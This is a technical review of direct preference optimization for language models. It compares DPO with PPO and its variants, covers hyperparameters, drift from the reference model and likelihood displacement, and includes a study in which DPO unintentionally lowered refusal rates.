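In that last comparison, PPO was trained with the true reward, so errors in a reward model cannot explain its lower results. The optimum of the shared objective gives the highest possible reward for its divergence, so these results mean that PPO failed to reach it. The researchers took care with the PPO baseline, trying both a library's standard settings and their own version, with rescaled rewards, further tuning and batches of 1,024 answers. However, the experiment tested only these implementations, on one small model and short texts,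 and it cannot establish how a better implementation would have done.

The summarisation experiment used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, trained on human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 judged the model's summaries against summaries written by people. At temperature 0, where the model always chooses the most probable next token, DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO won 57%. At higher temperatures, which make the choice more random, PPO's results could fall to the level of GPT-J before this training, while DPO's fell much less.

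The researchers also compared several models directly with PPO at temperature 0, its best setting. People judged the pairs of summaries, and so did GPT-4, using two different prompts. With one prompt, GPT-4 judged only which summary better covered the important points. With the other, it also considered conciseness.

| Compared with PPO at temperature 0 | Wins judged by people, % | GPT-4, simple prompt, % | GPT-4, concise prompt, % |
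|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, temperature 0.25 | 58 | 47 | 54 |
| SFT model, temperature 0.25 | 43 | 27 | 32 |
| PPO, temperature 1 | 17 | 13 | 12 |

PPO beat the SFT model on all three measures, so it had clearly learned something. DPO's lead over PPO is less certain. The 58% comes from 272 human judgements, which gives a margin of error of about six points either way even if every judgement was independent. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 slightly preferred PPO. People who judged the same DPO and PPO summaries agreed only 65% of the time, so many of the differences must have been small.

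The same models then summarised news articles, which neither had seen in preference training. Against the original human summaries, DPO won 36% of comparisons at temperature 0 and PPO won 26%. At temperature 0.25, DPO won 31% and PPO won 23%. This was early evidence that DPO's advantage in summarising could carry over to a different kind of text.

The dialogue task had no working PPO baseline. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, on 170,000 dialogues from a helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. They tried a publicly available PPO model trained on the same data but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the original Pythia model. As a rough substitute for PPO, they sampled 128 answers from a model fine-tuned on the preferred answers and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. DPO did as well as or better than this procedure, which takes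 a lot of compute. DPO was also the only method needing little compute whose answers GPT-4 preferred to the dataset's own preferred answers.

The dialogue result therefore shows that DPO works, but it is not evidence that DPO is better than well-run PPO. The sentiment and summarisation experiments support the narrower claim that a simple offline loss could match or beat the PPO implementations available to the researchers in 2023.

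### A training run in practice

The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a full DPO stage for two models that work in Japanese and English. For each prompt, the developers sampled four answers from the SFT model, and a larger language model scored them. If the scores differed enough, the highest-scoring answer became the preferred one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. To stop the model from simply learning to write longer or shorter answers, the developers discarded pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. This left 154,561 pairs for the smaller model and 144,131 for the larger.

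DPO still needed sampling and scoring, but the developers did both once, before training, and could inspect and filter the results. Because extra answers are cheap to generate and human labels are expensive, *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* proposes generating a larger pool of answers and paying for labels only on the most informative pairs.

During training, the program runs both answers in each pair through the policy and the frozen reference model. It adds up the log-probabilities of each answer's tokens, computes the loss and updates the policy. This takes two models in memory, compared with PPO's four. Because the answers never change, developers can compute the reference model's log-probabilities once, before the first update, and then unload that model. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) did this and kept only the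 policy in memory.

DPO can still need a lot of compute and memory when answers are long. *Deep-Reporter* (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on about 8,000 pairs, with sequences averaging nearly 7,000 tokens. The run took a little over three hours on eight H100 processors and used up to 73 GiB of memory on each. Its final loss was 0.024. A pair with that loss has a weight of about 0.02, and at the run's β of 0.1, the odds of its preferred answer over its rejected one have grown by a factor of about 10¹⁶.

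Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 for most tasks and 0.5 for summarisation, with a learning rate of 0.000001. *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue* (2026) calls 0.1 the standard default. *Towards Spec Learning* (2026) also used it, in small runs that used 1,000 pairs and trained only a set of matrices added to the model. *WildTrace* (2026) repeated the DPO stage of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, with a much larger β.

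| Run | Parameters | β | Learning rate | Pairs per batch | Passes over the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* | 8 and 32 billion | 0.5 | 0.0000009 | 256 | 2 |
| *Deep-Reporter* | 32 billion | 0.1 | 0.000005 | 64 | 1 |
| *Towards Spec Learning* | 32 billion | 0.1 | 0.000005 | 16 | 3 |
| *WildTrace* | 7 billion | 5 | 0.000001 | 32 | 1 |

The β of 5 is for a different version of the loss. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* explains that the Olmo recipe divides each answer's log-ratio by the answer's length before applying σ. For two answers of 200 tokens, β = 5 in this version has the same effect as β = 0.025 in the standard loss. At that length, it lets the model move further from the reference model than the usual β of 0.1 does, even though 5 is 50 times larger.

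DPO learning rates are very low. The peak rate for LLM-jp-4 was about 44 times lower for DPO than for SFT, and in *WildTrace* it was 80 times lower. DPO has no clipping or other limit on a single update, so these low rates probably contribute a lot to its reputation for stability.

DPO also needs more tuning than the 2023 results suggested. It has fewer settings that can go wrong than PPO, but a run with the wrong β or learning rate can fail just as badly. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) tried three values of β for each of three models, ranging from 0.01 to 0.3 overall, and chose a learning rate for one model that was a third of the rate for the other two. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compared 16 combinations of β, learning rate and training length on simulated customer-service tasks. One combination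 improved results on the airline, retail and banking tasks. Another reduced the banking score to 0.01, and a third damaged the model's earlier skills in the airline and retail tasks.

### DPO in recent recipes

DPO remains common in published recipes from 2025 and 2026, often as one stage among several. *Jais 2* (2026), on a family of models built mainly for Arabic, reports a DPO stage with over 200,000 pairs. OpenAI offers DPO as a commercial service, and *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) used it to train GPT-4.1 mini with values of β from 0.05 to 2.

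*Olmo 3* (2025) places DPO between SFT and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Its developers found that further SFT on answers from Qwen3 32B made the model worse, but that DPO improved it when they paired those same answers with much poorer ones. Answers that no longer help as SFT targets can therefore still be useful as the preferred answers in DPO.

For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the DPO stage raised the score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition from 73.5 to 76.0 and on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 75.8 to 81.9. The score for following exact instructions fell from 83.9 to 80.6, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 89.0. These changes are larger than the usual variation between repeated evaluations, where the standard deviation was below one point on each test. The developers also found that reinforcement learning brought larger gains after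 DPO than directly after SFT.

*Ministral 3* (2026), on a family of small models from Mistral AI, instead applies DPO after reinforcement learning for its reasoning models, to improve conversation and instruction following. It uses an online form of DPO that keeps the original loss, but the current model generates the answers and a reward model scores them, two steps that the original method had removed.

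## Why DPO can move away from its reference model

PPO's penalty is computed on answers that the policy has just generated, so it rises whenever the policy starts giving answers that the reference model finds improbable. DPO's loss contains the reference model too, and the survey by Liu and colleagues repeats the usual description of the KL constraint as implicitly built in. But the loss compares the two models only on the answers in the dataset, and only through one number per pair, the gap

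h = log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)).

DPO's loss for a preference pair is −log σ(βh), where h is the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one. When all the labels for a pair agree, the loss sets no upper limit on h. It also contains no term for answers outside the dataset. DPO generates no answers during training, so it never measures KL(π ‖ π_ref).

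### When one answer always wins

In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) consider a case where labellers always prefer one answer to another. The Bradley–Terry model can give a preference a probability of 1 only if the difference in reward is infinite. The optimal policy then gives the losing answer zero probability, whatever β is, because an infinite difference divided by β is still infinite.

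Real preferences are rarely so certain, but small samples can make them look that way. If 80% of people prefer the first answer, three labellers will still all choose it about half the time. Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, which can't show any disagreement, so DPO treats nearly every pair as a certain win. Opposite labels on similar pairs can offset each other, because the pairs share the model's parameters, but a large network can often fit them separately.

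Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the objective that PPO and DPO share. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it amounts to maximising the average of log(p / (1 − p)) minus the KL penalty, where p is the chance that the policy's answer beats another one. Raising p from 50% to 73% adds about 1 to the logarithm. So does raising it from 99% to 99.6%, an improvement hardly anyone would notice.

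Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), maximises the average of p itself. Since p cannot exceed 1, the reward is bounded and the penalty keeps its force. The loss for one pair becomes

(h − 1/(2β))².

The target of 1/(2β) comes from the case where one of two equally common answers always wins. If a tie counts as half a win, the winner has a 75% chance of being preferred to an answer drawn at random from the two, and the loser has a 25% chance. Dividing the difference of one half by β gives the target. The table shows the best gap for a single pair at β = 0.1, in nats.

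| Labels favouring the first answer | Best gap under DPO | Best gap under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.9 |
| 100% | No limit | 5 |

β has a slightly different meaning in the two columns, because DPO weighs the penalty against a reward and IPO weighs it against a probability. The more important difference is that IPO also reduces the gap if it overshoots the target, whereas DPO's gradient only weakens as the gap grows.

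*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that IPO's fixed target adds the same margin to every pair, so the trained model ranks a pair correctly only if that margin outweighs any bias the reference model has toward the rejected answer. For example, if the reference model gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −120 and the rejected answer −115, IPO's target of 5 nats at β = 0.1 makes them equally probable. At β = 0.5 the target is 1 nat, and the rejected answer remains 55 times as probable as the preferred one.

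The argument also applies to PPO in principle, since a perfectly fitted reward model would also give infinite rewards. But Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that reward models underfit such data in practice, which keeps the policy closer to the reference. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) likewise argues that DPO loses a source of regularisation by removing the reward model, and that its policies may become deterministic. Stopping early helps, but even a single pass over the data can produce an enormous gap, as in the *Deep-Reporter* run.

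The gap h can grow without limit while drift from the reference stays limited. For example, if the reference gives each of two answers a probability of one half, a policy that always gives the preferred one has an infinite h but a KL divergence of only 0.69 nats. The damage in this case is a loss of variety, and β no longer controls how much is lost. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes the unbounded implicit reward as overwhelming the KL term.

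A limited gap does not guarantee small drift either. As *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes, both IPO and DPO control the ratio between two answers' probabilities but not how far each probability moves from the reference. Suppose the reference gives three answers probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the only pair in the dataset prefers the first to the second. A policy with probabilities of 0.0148, 0.0001 and 0.9851 has a gap of about 5 nats, which is IPO's target at β = 0.1. Its IPO loss is therefore almost zero, even though it gives the third answer, which is not in the dataset, more than 98% of the time.

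### Answers outside the dataset

Theorem 4.1 of *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) states that every policy PPO can reach by fitting a reward model to a dataset and optimising it perfectly also minimises the DPO loss on that dataset, but that PPO cannot reach some of the policies that minimise the DPO loss.

The first half follows from DPO's derivation. The implicit reward of a reward model's optimal policy equals the model's scores, up to a constant for each prompt. If the reward model minimizes the loss on the preference pairs, so does the policy. DPO can therefore reach any solution in which PPO exploits a mistake in its reward model. A counterexample with three answers and one preference pair proves the second half.

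| | Answer 1 (preferred) | Answer 2 (rejected) | Answer 3 (not in the data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| PPO's optimum | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One of DPO's optima | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |

If the policy gives the first two answers probabilities a and b, the DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β). The loss reaches its minimum of zero when b is zero, for any positive a, however small, so DPO allows the policy to put the remaining probability on any other answer. PPO cannot move any of it to the third answer, because the reference gives that answer zero probability and the KL penalty would be infinite.

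But a language model gives every possible answer some probability, so the second half of the theorem no longer holds. Any policy π maximises the reward β · log(π / π_ref) under the penalty. If π minimises the DPO loss, this reward minimises the reward model's loss, so PPO could end at the same π. Zeng and colleagues note that preference data do not generally determine a single best-fitting reward function. A reward model that overrated the third answer would lead PPO to that answer too.

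PPO would still subtract a penalty for the move, about 1.8 points of reward at β = 0.1 if the reference model gave the third answer a probability of one in a billion. The DPO loss contains no such penalty.

The DPO loss also doesn't push the policy towards the third answer, so a run that starts at the reference and stops after a finite time need not move towards it. In the simplest model, each answer has its own adjustable score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. DPO's gradient raises the preferred answer's score, lowers the rejected answer's by the same amount and leaves the third answer's unchanged. If the preferred, rejected and third answers start with probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, these become 0.990, 0.007 and 0.003 when the log-probability gap between the first two reaches 5 nats, so the third answer becomes rarer. The third answer can gain probability for a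 while if the preferred answer starts out improbable. For example, its probability rises to 0.27 before falling again if the three start at 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. A rise to 0.9 would require the update to change the third answer's score too, which can happen in a neural network because all answers share its parameters.

Xu and colleagues tested this with small networks on eight prompts and eight possible answers. The correct answer to each prompt was known, and the dataset covered only some of the possible pairs. DPO gave some answers outside the data a higher probability than the reference model did, in one case 0.23 instead of 0.11. The reward model also overrated answers outside the data, but PPO gave them low probabilities and found the correct policy.

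This experiment addresses both objections to the counterexample, since the reference gave the answer a probability well above zero and training was finite. But the answer's probability only doubled, remaining far from the 0.9 in the table, and the problem had just eight possible answers. PPO can try all eight many times, so its penalty acts on every mistake. In a language model, the policy samples only a tiny share of the possible answers, although these are by definition the ones it is likely to give.

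### How much the data must cover

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) object in *The Importance of Online Data* that the counterexample lets DPO's implicit reward be arbitrarily wrong and relies on a preference that is always certain. They instead consider an implicit reward that is accurate on average over answers drawn from the reference model, which is about the best that fitting a dataset can achieve.

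Small errors in DPO's implicit reward can shift probability to answers outside the data. Suppose the reference model gives probability to only the first two of three answers, and the implicit reward of each is 0.01 too low. At β = 0.1, each answer's probability is e^(−0.1), or about 0.905, times its optimal value. The missing 9.5% goes to the third answer, which has zero probability under the reference model, so the KL divergence from the reference is infinite. Song and colleagues prove a similar result for IPO, so its bounded target does not solve the problem.

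Their positive results depend on coverage, the extent to which the data include the answers a policy might give. Global coverage requires a constant C such that

π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ≤ C

for every policy π and every answer y. The reference must therefore give every possible answer a probability of at least about 1/C. When this holds, DPO's shortfall from the optimum is at most proportional to C · √error, where the error is the average squared error of its implicit reward.

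For RLHF, the ratio only has to be bounded for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference. The reason is simple. The optimal policy must score at least as well on the penalised objective as the reference, which has no penalty. Its penalty therefore cannot exceed the reward it gains. If the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, the gain is at most 2R, and

KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ 2R/β.

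The shortfall is then proportional to C′ · √error, where C′ is the largest ratio among policies within this distance. C′ is never larger than C, because C is the largest ratio among all policies.

For language models, both guarantees are very loose. An ordinary answer with a log-probability of −120 makes C at least 10⁵², and less likely answers make it larger. For RLHF with rewards between −2 and 2 and β = 0.1, the limit on the divergence is 40 nats, which allows extreme changes. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a policy with a bounded divergence can still have exponentially large probability ratios, and they have to assume that C′ is reasonably small. They also assume that the reward model's scores are bounded and that RLHF finds the exact optimum, which real PPO runs may not do. A language model's reference never gives an answer zero probability, so the infinite divergence becomes finite.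 If the third answer had a reference probability of one in a billion, the 9.5% leak would add about 1.7 nats.

The theory therefore helps explain why DPO can drift further from its reference model than PPO, but it is less useful for explaining how much further. PPO's penalty is applied to the policy's own answers, so it limits drift even where the data are sparse, while DPO relies on the data to cover the answers the model may come to generate.

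### Adding a penalty on fresh answers

The most direct remedy is to add what DPO lacks, a measure of the policy's divergence from the reference model on its own answers. Song and colleagues' hybrid preference optimization (HyPO) keeps the DPO loss on the fixed pairs and adds λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref), estimated on answers newly sampled from the current policy. The gradient of this term weights each new answer by its log-ratio, as PPO's penalty does when it is part of the reward. The new answers don't have to be labeled, so HyPO needs no reward model or value model, but it does require the sampling that DPO was designed to avoid.

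Song and colleagues compared the two methods on summaries of Reddit posts, using Pythia models, one pass over the data and three random seeds. They used GPT-4 to judge the summaries.

| Model | Method | Win rate, % | KL from reference, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2 | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4 | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4 | 69.0 |
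| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5 | 49.0 |

The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so the larger DPO model had drifted by at least 1.3 nats per token on average. A typical summary was about 10³⁰ times as probable under this model as under its reference. This is much stronger evidence of drift than the toy examples, and it comes from ordinary training, with a single pass over the dataset. The difference grew when Song and colleagues trained the larger model for five passes.

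HyPO reduced the divergence by 40% in the smaller model and 29% in the larger, much more than the variation between seeds. The gain in win rate is less certain for the smaller model, where the standard deviation was about 2.5 points for each method. HyPO's drift was still large, and Song and colleagues say its win rates remained below those reported for PPO.

They also trained the last four layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct on general chat data. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of ten, DPO lowered the model's score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO lowered it only to 8.09. On AlpacaEval 2.0, HyPO had a length-corrected win rate of 30.7%, compared with 28.4% for DPO.

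Other methods from the same period add a forward KL term, using answers that developers can sample from the reference model once, before training. But this term mainly protects answers that the reference already gives, and it can miss a new answer that only the policy produces.

### A steeper penalty

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue that the KL divergence is too weak a penalty to prevent over-optimisation. They use the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of (u − 1)² over answers from the reference model, where u = π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x).

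In the earlier example, the policy gives an answer one time in five that the reference would give once in a billion times. Its KL divergence from the reference is only 3.6 nats, but its chi-squared divergence is about 40 million. The chi-squared divergence is therefore a much better warning that the policy depends on an answer about which the data contain almost no evidence.

Adding half of this divergence to the KL penalty changes the optimum and therefore the implicit reward, which goes from β · log u to β · (u + log u), again up to a constant. Huang and colleagues call their method, χPO, a one-line change to DPO.

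The change matters most when an answer becomes much more probable. Suppose β is 0.1 and the rejected answer's probability doesn't change. Under DPO, the preferred answer has to become 3.5 billion times as probable before the pair's weight in the gradient falls to 0.1. With the new implicit reward, a factor of 20 is enough. The added term has little effect when the gap grows because the rejected answer becomes less probable. If the preferred answer's probability doesn't change, the rejected answer must still become about a billion times less probable before the weight falls to 0.1.

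Huang and colleagues prove that χPO needs the data to cover only the policy it is compared with, such as the best policy, instead of every response a model might produce. Song and colleagues had conjectured that the KL penalty is too weak for this kind of guarantee, even in RLHF. χPO restores caution about answers with little support in the data. It is still an offline method, so it does not measure the model's outputs after training.

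### Moving the reference

Trust region DPO (TR-DPO), from 2024, updates the reference model during training. It either moves the reference's parameters a little towards the policy's at each update or replaces the reference with a copy of the policy at intervals.

After the reference is replaced, every gap h is zero again and every pair regains a weight of 0.5. The policy therefore stays close to a recent version of itself, but no constraint keeps it near the SFT model. If each of ten rounds added a gap of 5 nats on the same pair, the total gap from the original model would be 50 nats. The moving reference works more like PPO's old policy than like PPO's reference model. It can help if the original reference is limiting useful learning, but it does not prevent drift from the starting point.

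The iterative DPO that Xu and colleagues tested also makes the latest model the new reference in each round. It generates new answers and uses a reward model to label them, so later rounds train on answers the model has begun to produce. This addresses the gap in coverage, which moving the reference alone does not. Xu and colleagues also found that a slowly moving reference improved PPO on programming tasks, where a fixed reference may have been too restrictive.

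### Adding PPO's clipping

*Proximal Preference Optimization* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) combines DPO with PPO's limit on each update. Its method, P²O, copies the policy at the start of each batch and takes three gradient steps. It multiplies each answer's implicit reward by ρ, the ratio of the whole answer's probability under the current policy to its probability under the copy. It computes the gap between the two answers' weighted rewards with and without clipping ρ to between 0.85 and 1.15, and uses the smaller gap. A separate KL penalty, with weight λ, discourages divergence from the reference model.

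In one experiment with GPT-2, raising the KL penalty's weight λ from 0 to 0.1 reduced the divergence from the reference from about 1.0 to 0.3 nats per token, while accuracy stayed at about 0.54. Clipping was on throughout, so this is evidence that the KL penalty reduces drift, but it doesn't show whether clipping does.

The accuracy is the share of 100 held-out pairs for which the implicit reward ranks the preferred answer higher. Guessing would give 0.5, and the margin of error with 100 pairs is about ten points either way. An accuracy that stays at 0.54 across values of λ is therefore compatible with the model having learned almost nothing about the preferences at any of them. The measure also doesn't show whether the model's own answers improved, because it only reflects changes in the probabilities of existing answers. Training used only 400 pairs per dataset, and the result leaves open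 whether the stronger penalty would reduce useful learning in a model that had learned more.

The evidence for clipping is that removing it from P²O raised the divergence to about 61 nats per token and lowered accuracy to 0.48. However, ordinary DPO and IPO have no clipping either, and in a comparison on the same model and dataset their divergences were only 1.1 and 0.9, against 0.9 for P²O. Multiplying by ρ probably makes the loss far more volatile, and clipping then limits this volatility, which DPO did not have.

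P²O's theoretical limit on each update assumes that the ratios are within the clipping range for the answers in the dataset. But the divergence also depends on all the other answers, as Wang and colleagues showed for PPO. P²O generates no answers during training, so its penalty, unlike HyPO's, cannot account for answers outside the dataset.

### Dropping the reference model

SimPO (simple preference optimization), which Meng, Xia and Chen introduced in 2024, goes in the opposite direction and removes the reference model. Its loss for one pair is

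−log σ( (β/|y_w|) · log π(y_w | x) − (β/|y_l|) · log π(y_l | x) − γ ),

where |y| is the number of tokens in an answer and γ is a target margin. The implicit reward is now β times the answer's average log-probability per token, which is close to what determines whether the model will generate it. SimPO therefore keeps training on a pair that DPO would consider settled because the preferred answer has gained a lot, even though it is still the less probable of the two. It also needs only one model in memory, and dividing by length removes the advantage that a sum of log-probabilities gives to short answers.

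But SimPO's loss no longer derives from the shared objective. DPO's loss compares each pair's probabilities with those under the reference, so a preferred answer that was improbable under the reference does not have to become more probable than the rejected one. SimPO uses the same target margin for every pair, however far the model must move to reach it. Its β sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in probability, but no longer sets a penalty for moving away from a reference model.

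SimPO's weight on each pair still shrinks as the margin grows, unlike the constant weight in the "unlikelihood" objective, but it can shrink very late. With β = 2, γ = 1 and answers of 200 tokens, the weight falls to 0.1 only when the preferred answer leads by 1.6 nats per token, or 320 nats in total. In standard DPO with β = 0.1, the weight reaches 0.1 when the preferred answer's lead has grown by 22 nats relative to the reference model. In that case, only the learning rate, the length of training and the choice of data keep a SimPO model near its starting point, and how much of its earlier behaviour and values survives has to be measured.

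## Why preferred answers can lose probability under DPO

DPO's loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two answers in a pair change relative to each other, so it can be the same whether the preferred answer's probability rises or falls. Suppose training halves the preferred answer's probability and cuts the rejected answer's to a twentieth of its original value. The odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one grow tenfold, and at β = 0.1 the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.585. The loss would fall by the same amount if the preferred answer became ten times as probable and the rejected answer's probability did not change.

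The two cases affect all the other answers differently. If both answers in the pair start at 2%, the first change leaves them at 1% and 0.1%, and the missing 2.9 percentage points go to answers outside the pair. The second change moves 18 percentage points from those other answers to the preferred one.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term likelihood displacement for a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred answers while the loss improves. It calls the displacement benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

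### How one answer drags down another

DPO's gradient pushes the preferred answer's probability up, so a fall needs an explanation. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) analyses a single training step, assuming that answers do not affect one another. An answer's probability then rises whenever the answer wins a larger share of its comparisons in the data than the model predicts. An answer that won its only comparison has a 100% share, and the model always predicts less than that, so the answer's probability should always rise.

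In an experiment with one training step on a single pair of answers, the preferred answer gained probability and the rejected one lost it. An answer similar in meaning to the preferred one also gained probability. When Kim and colleagues took one step on a whole dataset, many of the preferred answers lost probability. They attribute this partly to similarities in meaning, which let an update meant for one answer affect others.

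Razin and colleagues show that longer training on a single preference pair can be enough to lower the preferred answer's probability. At each position, a language model computes an internal state, which is a list of numbers, and compares it with a list for each token. The closer the match, the higher the token's score in the softmax. To separate two tokens, DPO moves the internal state in the direction of the preferred token's list minus the rejected token's. If the two lists are similar, most of what they share cancels, and the remaining direction may have little to do with the preferred token.

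An invented example shows the effect. Each token has two numbers, one for how affirmative it is and one for everything else. The preferred token "No" is (−2, 1) and the rejected token "Never" is (−3, 0), so the update moves the internal state by (−2, 1) − (−3, 0) = (1, 1).

| Token | Its numbers | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | (−2, 1) | −1 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
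| Never (rejected) | (−3, 0) | −3 | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| Yes | (2, 0) | +2 | 0.05 | 0.53 |

"Never" is more negative than "No", so training that moves the model away from "Never" also moves it towards "Yes". This raises the odds of "No" over "Never" and lowers the DPO loss, but it also makes "Yes" the most likely answer. Real training also adjusts the numbers that represent the tokens, which pushes up the preferred token's probability, so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

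Razin and colleagues observed this pattern in real models. They trained the models to answer with one token when asked whether they agree with a statement. After one pass of SFT on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on a single prompt, and repeated this with ten different prompts. The table gives the average probability of the preferred token before DPO and after its largest fall during training.

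| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Before | After | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 | 0.27 | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 | 0.01 | Variants of "no" and of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 | 0.44 | Variants of "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 | 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 | 0.39 | Variants of "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

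The largest fall in the table, from 0.99 to 0.03, was benign because the probability went to other ways of writing "yes". The harmful falls occurred when the preferred and rejected tokens had similar meanings. Skipping SFT gave similar results, as did using IPO, the variant of DPO with a bounded target. The cause cannot be a conflict between training examples or a lack of model capacity, two explanations from earlier papers, because there was only one prompt and each answer was one token.

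### Predicting which pairs cause it

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a measure called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. For each answer, it adds up the model's internal states at all positions, which gives one total for the preferred answer, H_w, and one for the rejected answer, H_l. The score is

H_w · H_l − H_w · H_w,

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. If H_w is (10, 2) and H_l is (12, 3), the score is 126 − 104 = 22, which predicts a fall in the preferred answer. If H_l is (2, 10) instead, the score is 40 − 104 = −64. The derivation treats the internal states as if training could adjust each one freely, and it replaces a set of coefficients, which were mostly positive in practice, with 1. The score therefore needed an empirical test.

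The researchers ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, by their CHES scores and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The higher a group's scores, the more the probability of its preferred answers fell, and in the groups with the lowest scores it rose. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, which an earlier paper had proposed as a warning sign, did not predict the falls. Computing the scores takes only one pass of the model over the data and no training. However, because internal states in current models nearly all point in broadly similar directions, a pair gets a higher score when the rejected answer is longer.

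### Training to refuse that reduced refusals

The most worrying result comes from a safety experiment. Razin and colleagues tried to increase refusals in Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. If only one answer was a refusal, the researchers marked it as the preferred answer. If both were refusals or neither was, a general reward model chose between them.

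After DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. The training had no competing goal, such as helpfulness, that could explain the drop.

More than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. DPO lowered the probability of one refusal in each of these pairs, which also made similar refusals less likely, and probability moved to compliant answers. Training only on pairs of refusals lowered the refusal rate, as did training only on pairs of harmful answers.

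The dataset was unusual because most of its pairs had little to do with its purpose. Choosing between two refusals teaches a model nothing about whether to refuse, and developers could have found and removed such pairs by inspecting the data, without a new measure. But such pairs can easily arise when developers run further DPO on a model that is already fairly safe, because most of its answers to unsafe requests will be refusals.

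### The squeezing effect

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes a second mechanism, which depends on how probable the rejected answer is. When a gradient step pushes one token down, the softmax raises the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability. The most likely of these gets the biggest increase, so less likely ones can lose probability even though their scores rise. In the example below, one large step pushes down only token D.

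| Token | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | +1.2 | 0.79 |
| B | 0.25 | +0.5 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.10 | +0.2 | 0.05 |
| D (rejected) | 0.05 | −1.9 | 0.003 |

D's probability started at only 0.05, so most of A's 0.19 gain came from B and C. If the preferred answer begins with C, lowering D's probability has halved C's. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. It is stronger when the distribution is concentrated on a few tokens and when the rejected token is already improbable.

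DPO also pushes the preferred answer up. At the first token where the two answers differ, this push exactly cancels the squeeze on the other tokens. After that token, the two answers' tokens follow different text, so the cancellation is no longer exact. Shared parameters can then spread the effect to other answers.

This problem is especially likely with fixed datasets, because people or other models wrote the answers, and the model being trained may assign very low probability to the rejected ones. DPO's weighting does little to prevent it, because every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, even if the model would almost never generate the rejected answer. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) identifies the same problem in models that process images and text, where such "easy negatives" can receive a gradient that is too large and noisy.

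To find out where the probability went, Ren and Sutherland trained models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs and tracked the probability of many kinds of answer. During DPO, the preferred answers, the rejected answers and rephrasings of both lost probability. Rephrasings of the preferred answers lost it more slowly than rephrasings of the rejected ones, so the models were learning something about the preference.

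The researchers then looked at the token to which the model gave the highest probability at each position of the preferred answer. Over eight passes through the data, the total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63, faster than that of the preferred answers during SFT, which rose from −130 to −90. The model was giving more probability to its existing first choices, whether or not they were good. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this may explain why some models repeat phrases after preference training. The recipes described earlier use only one to three passes, so the effect is probably smaller in ordinary use.

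### When a fall is harmless

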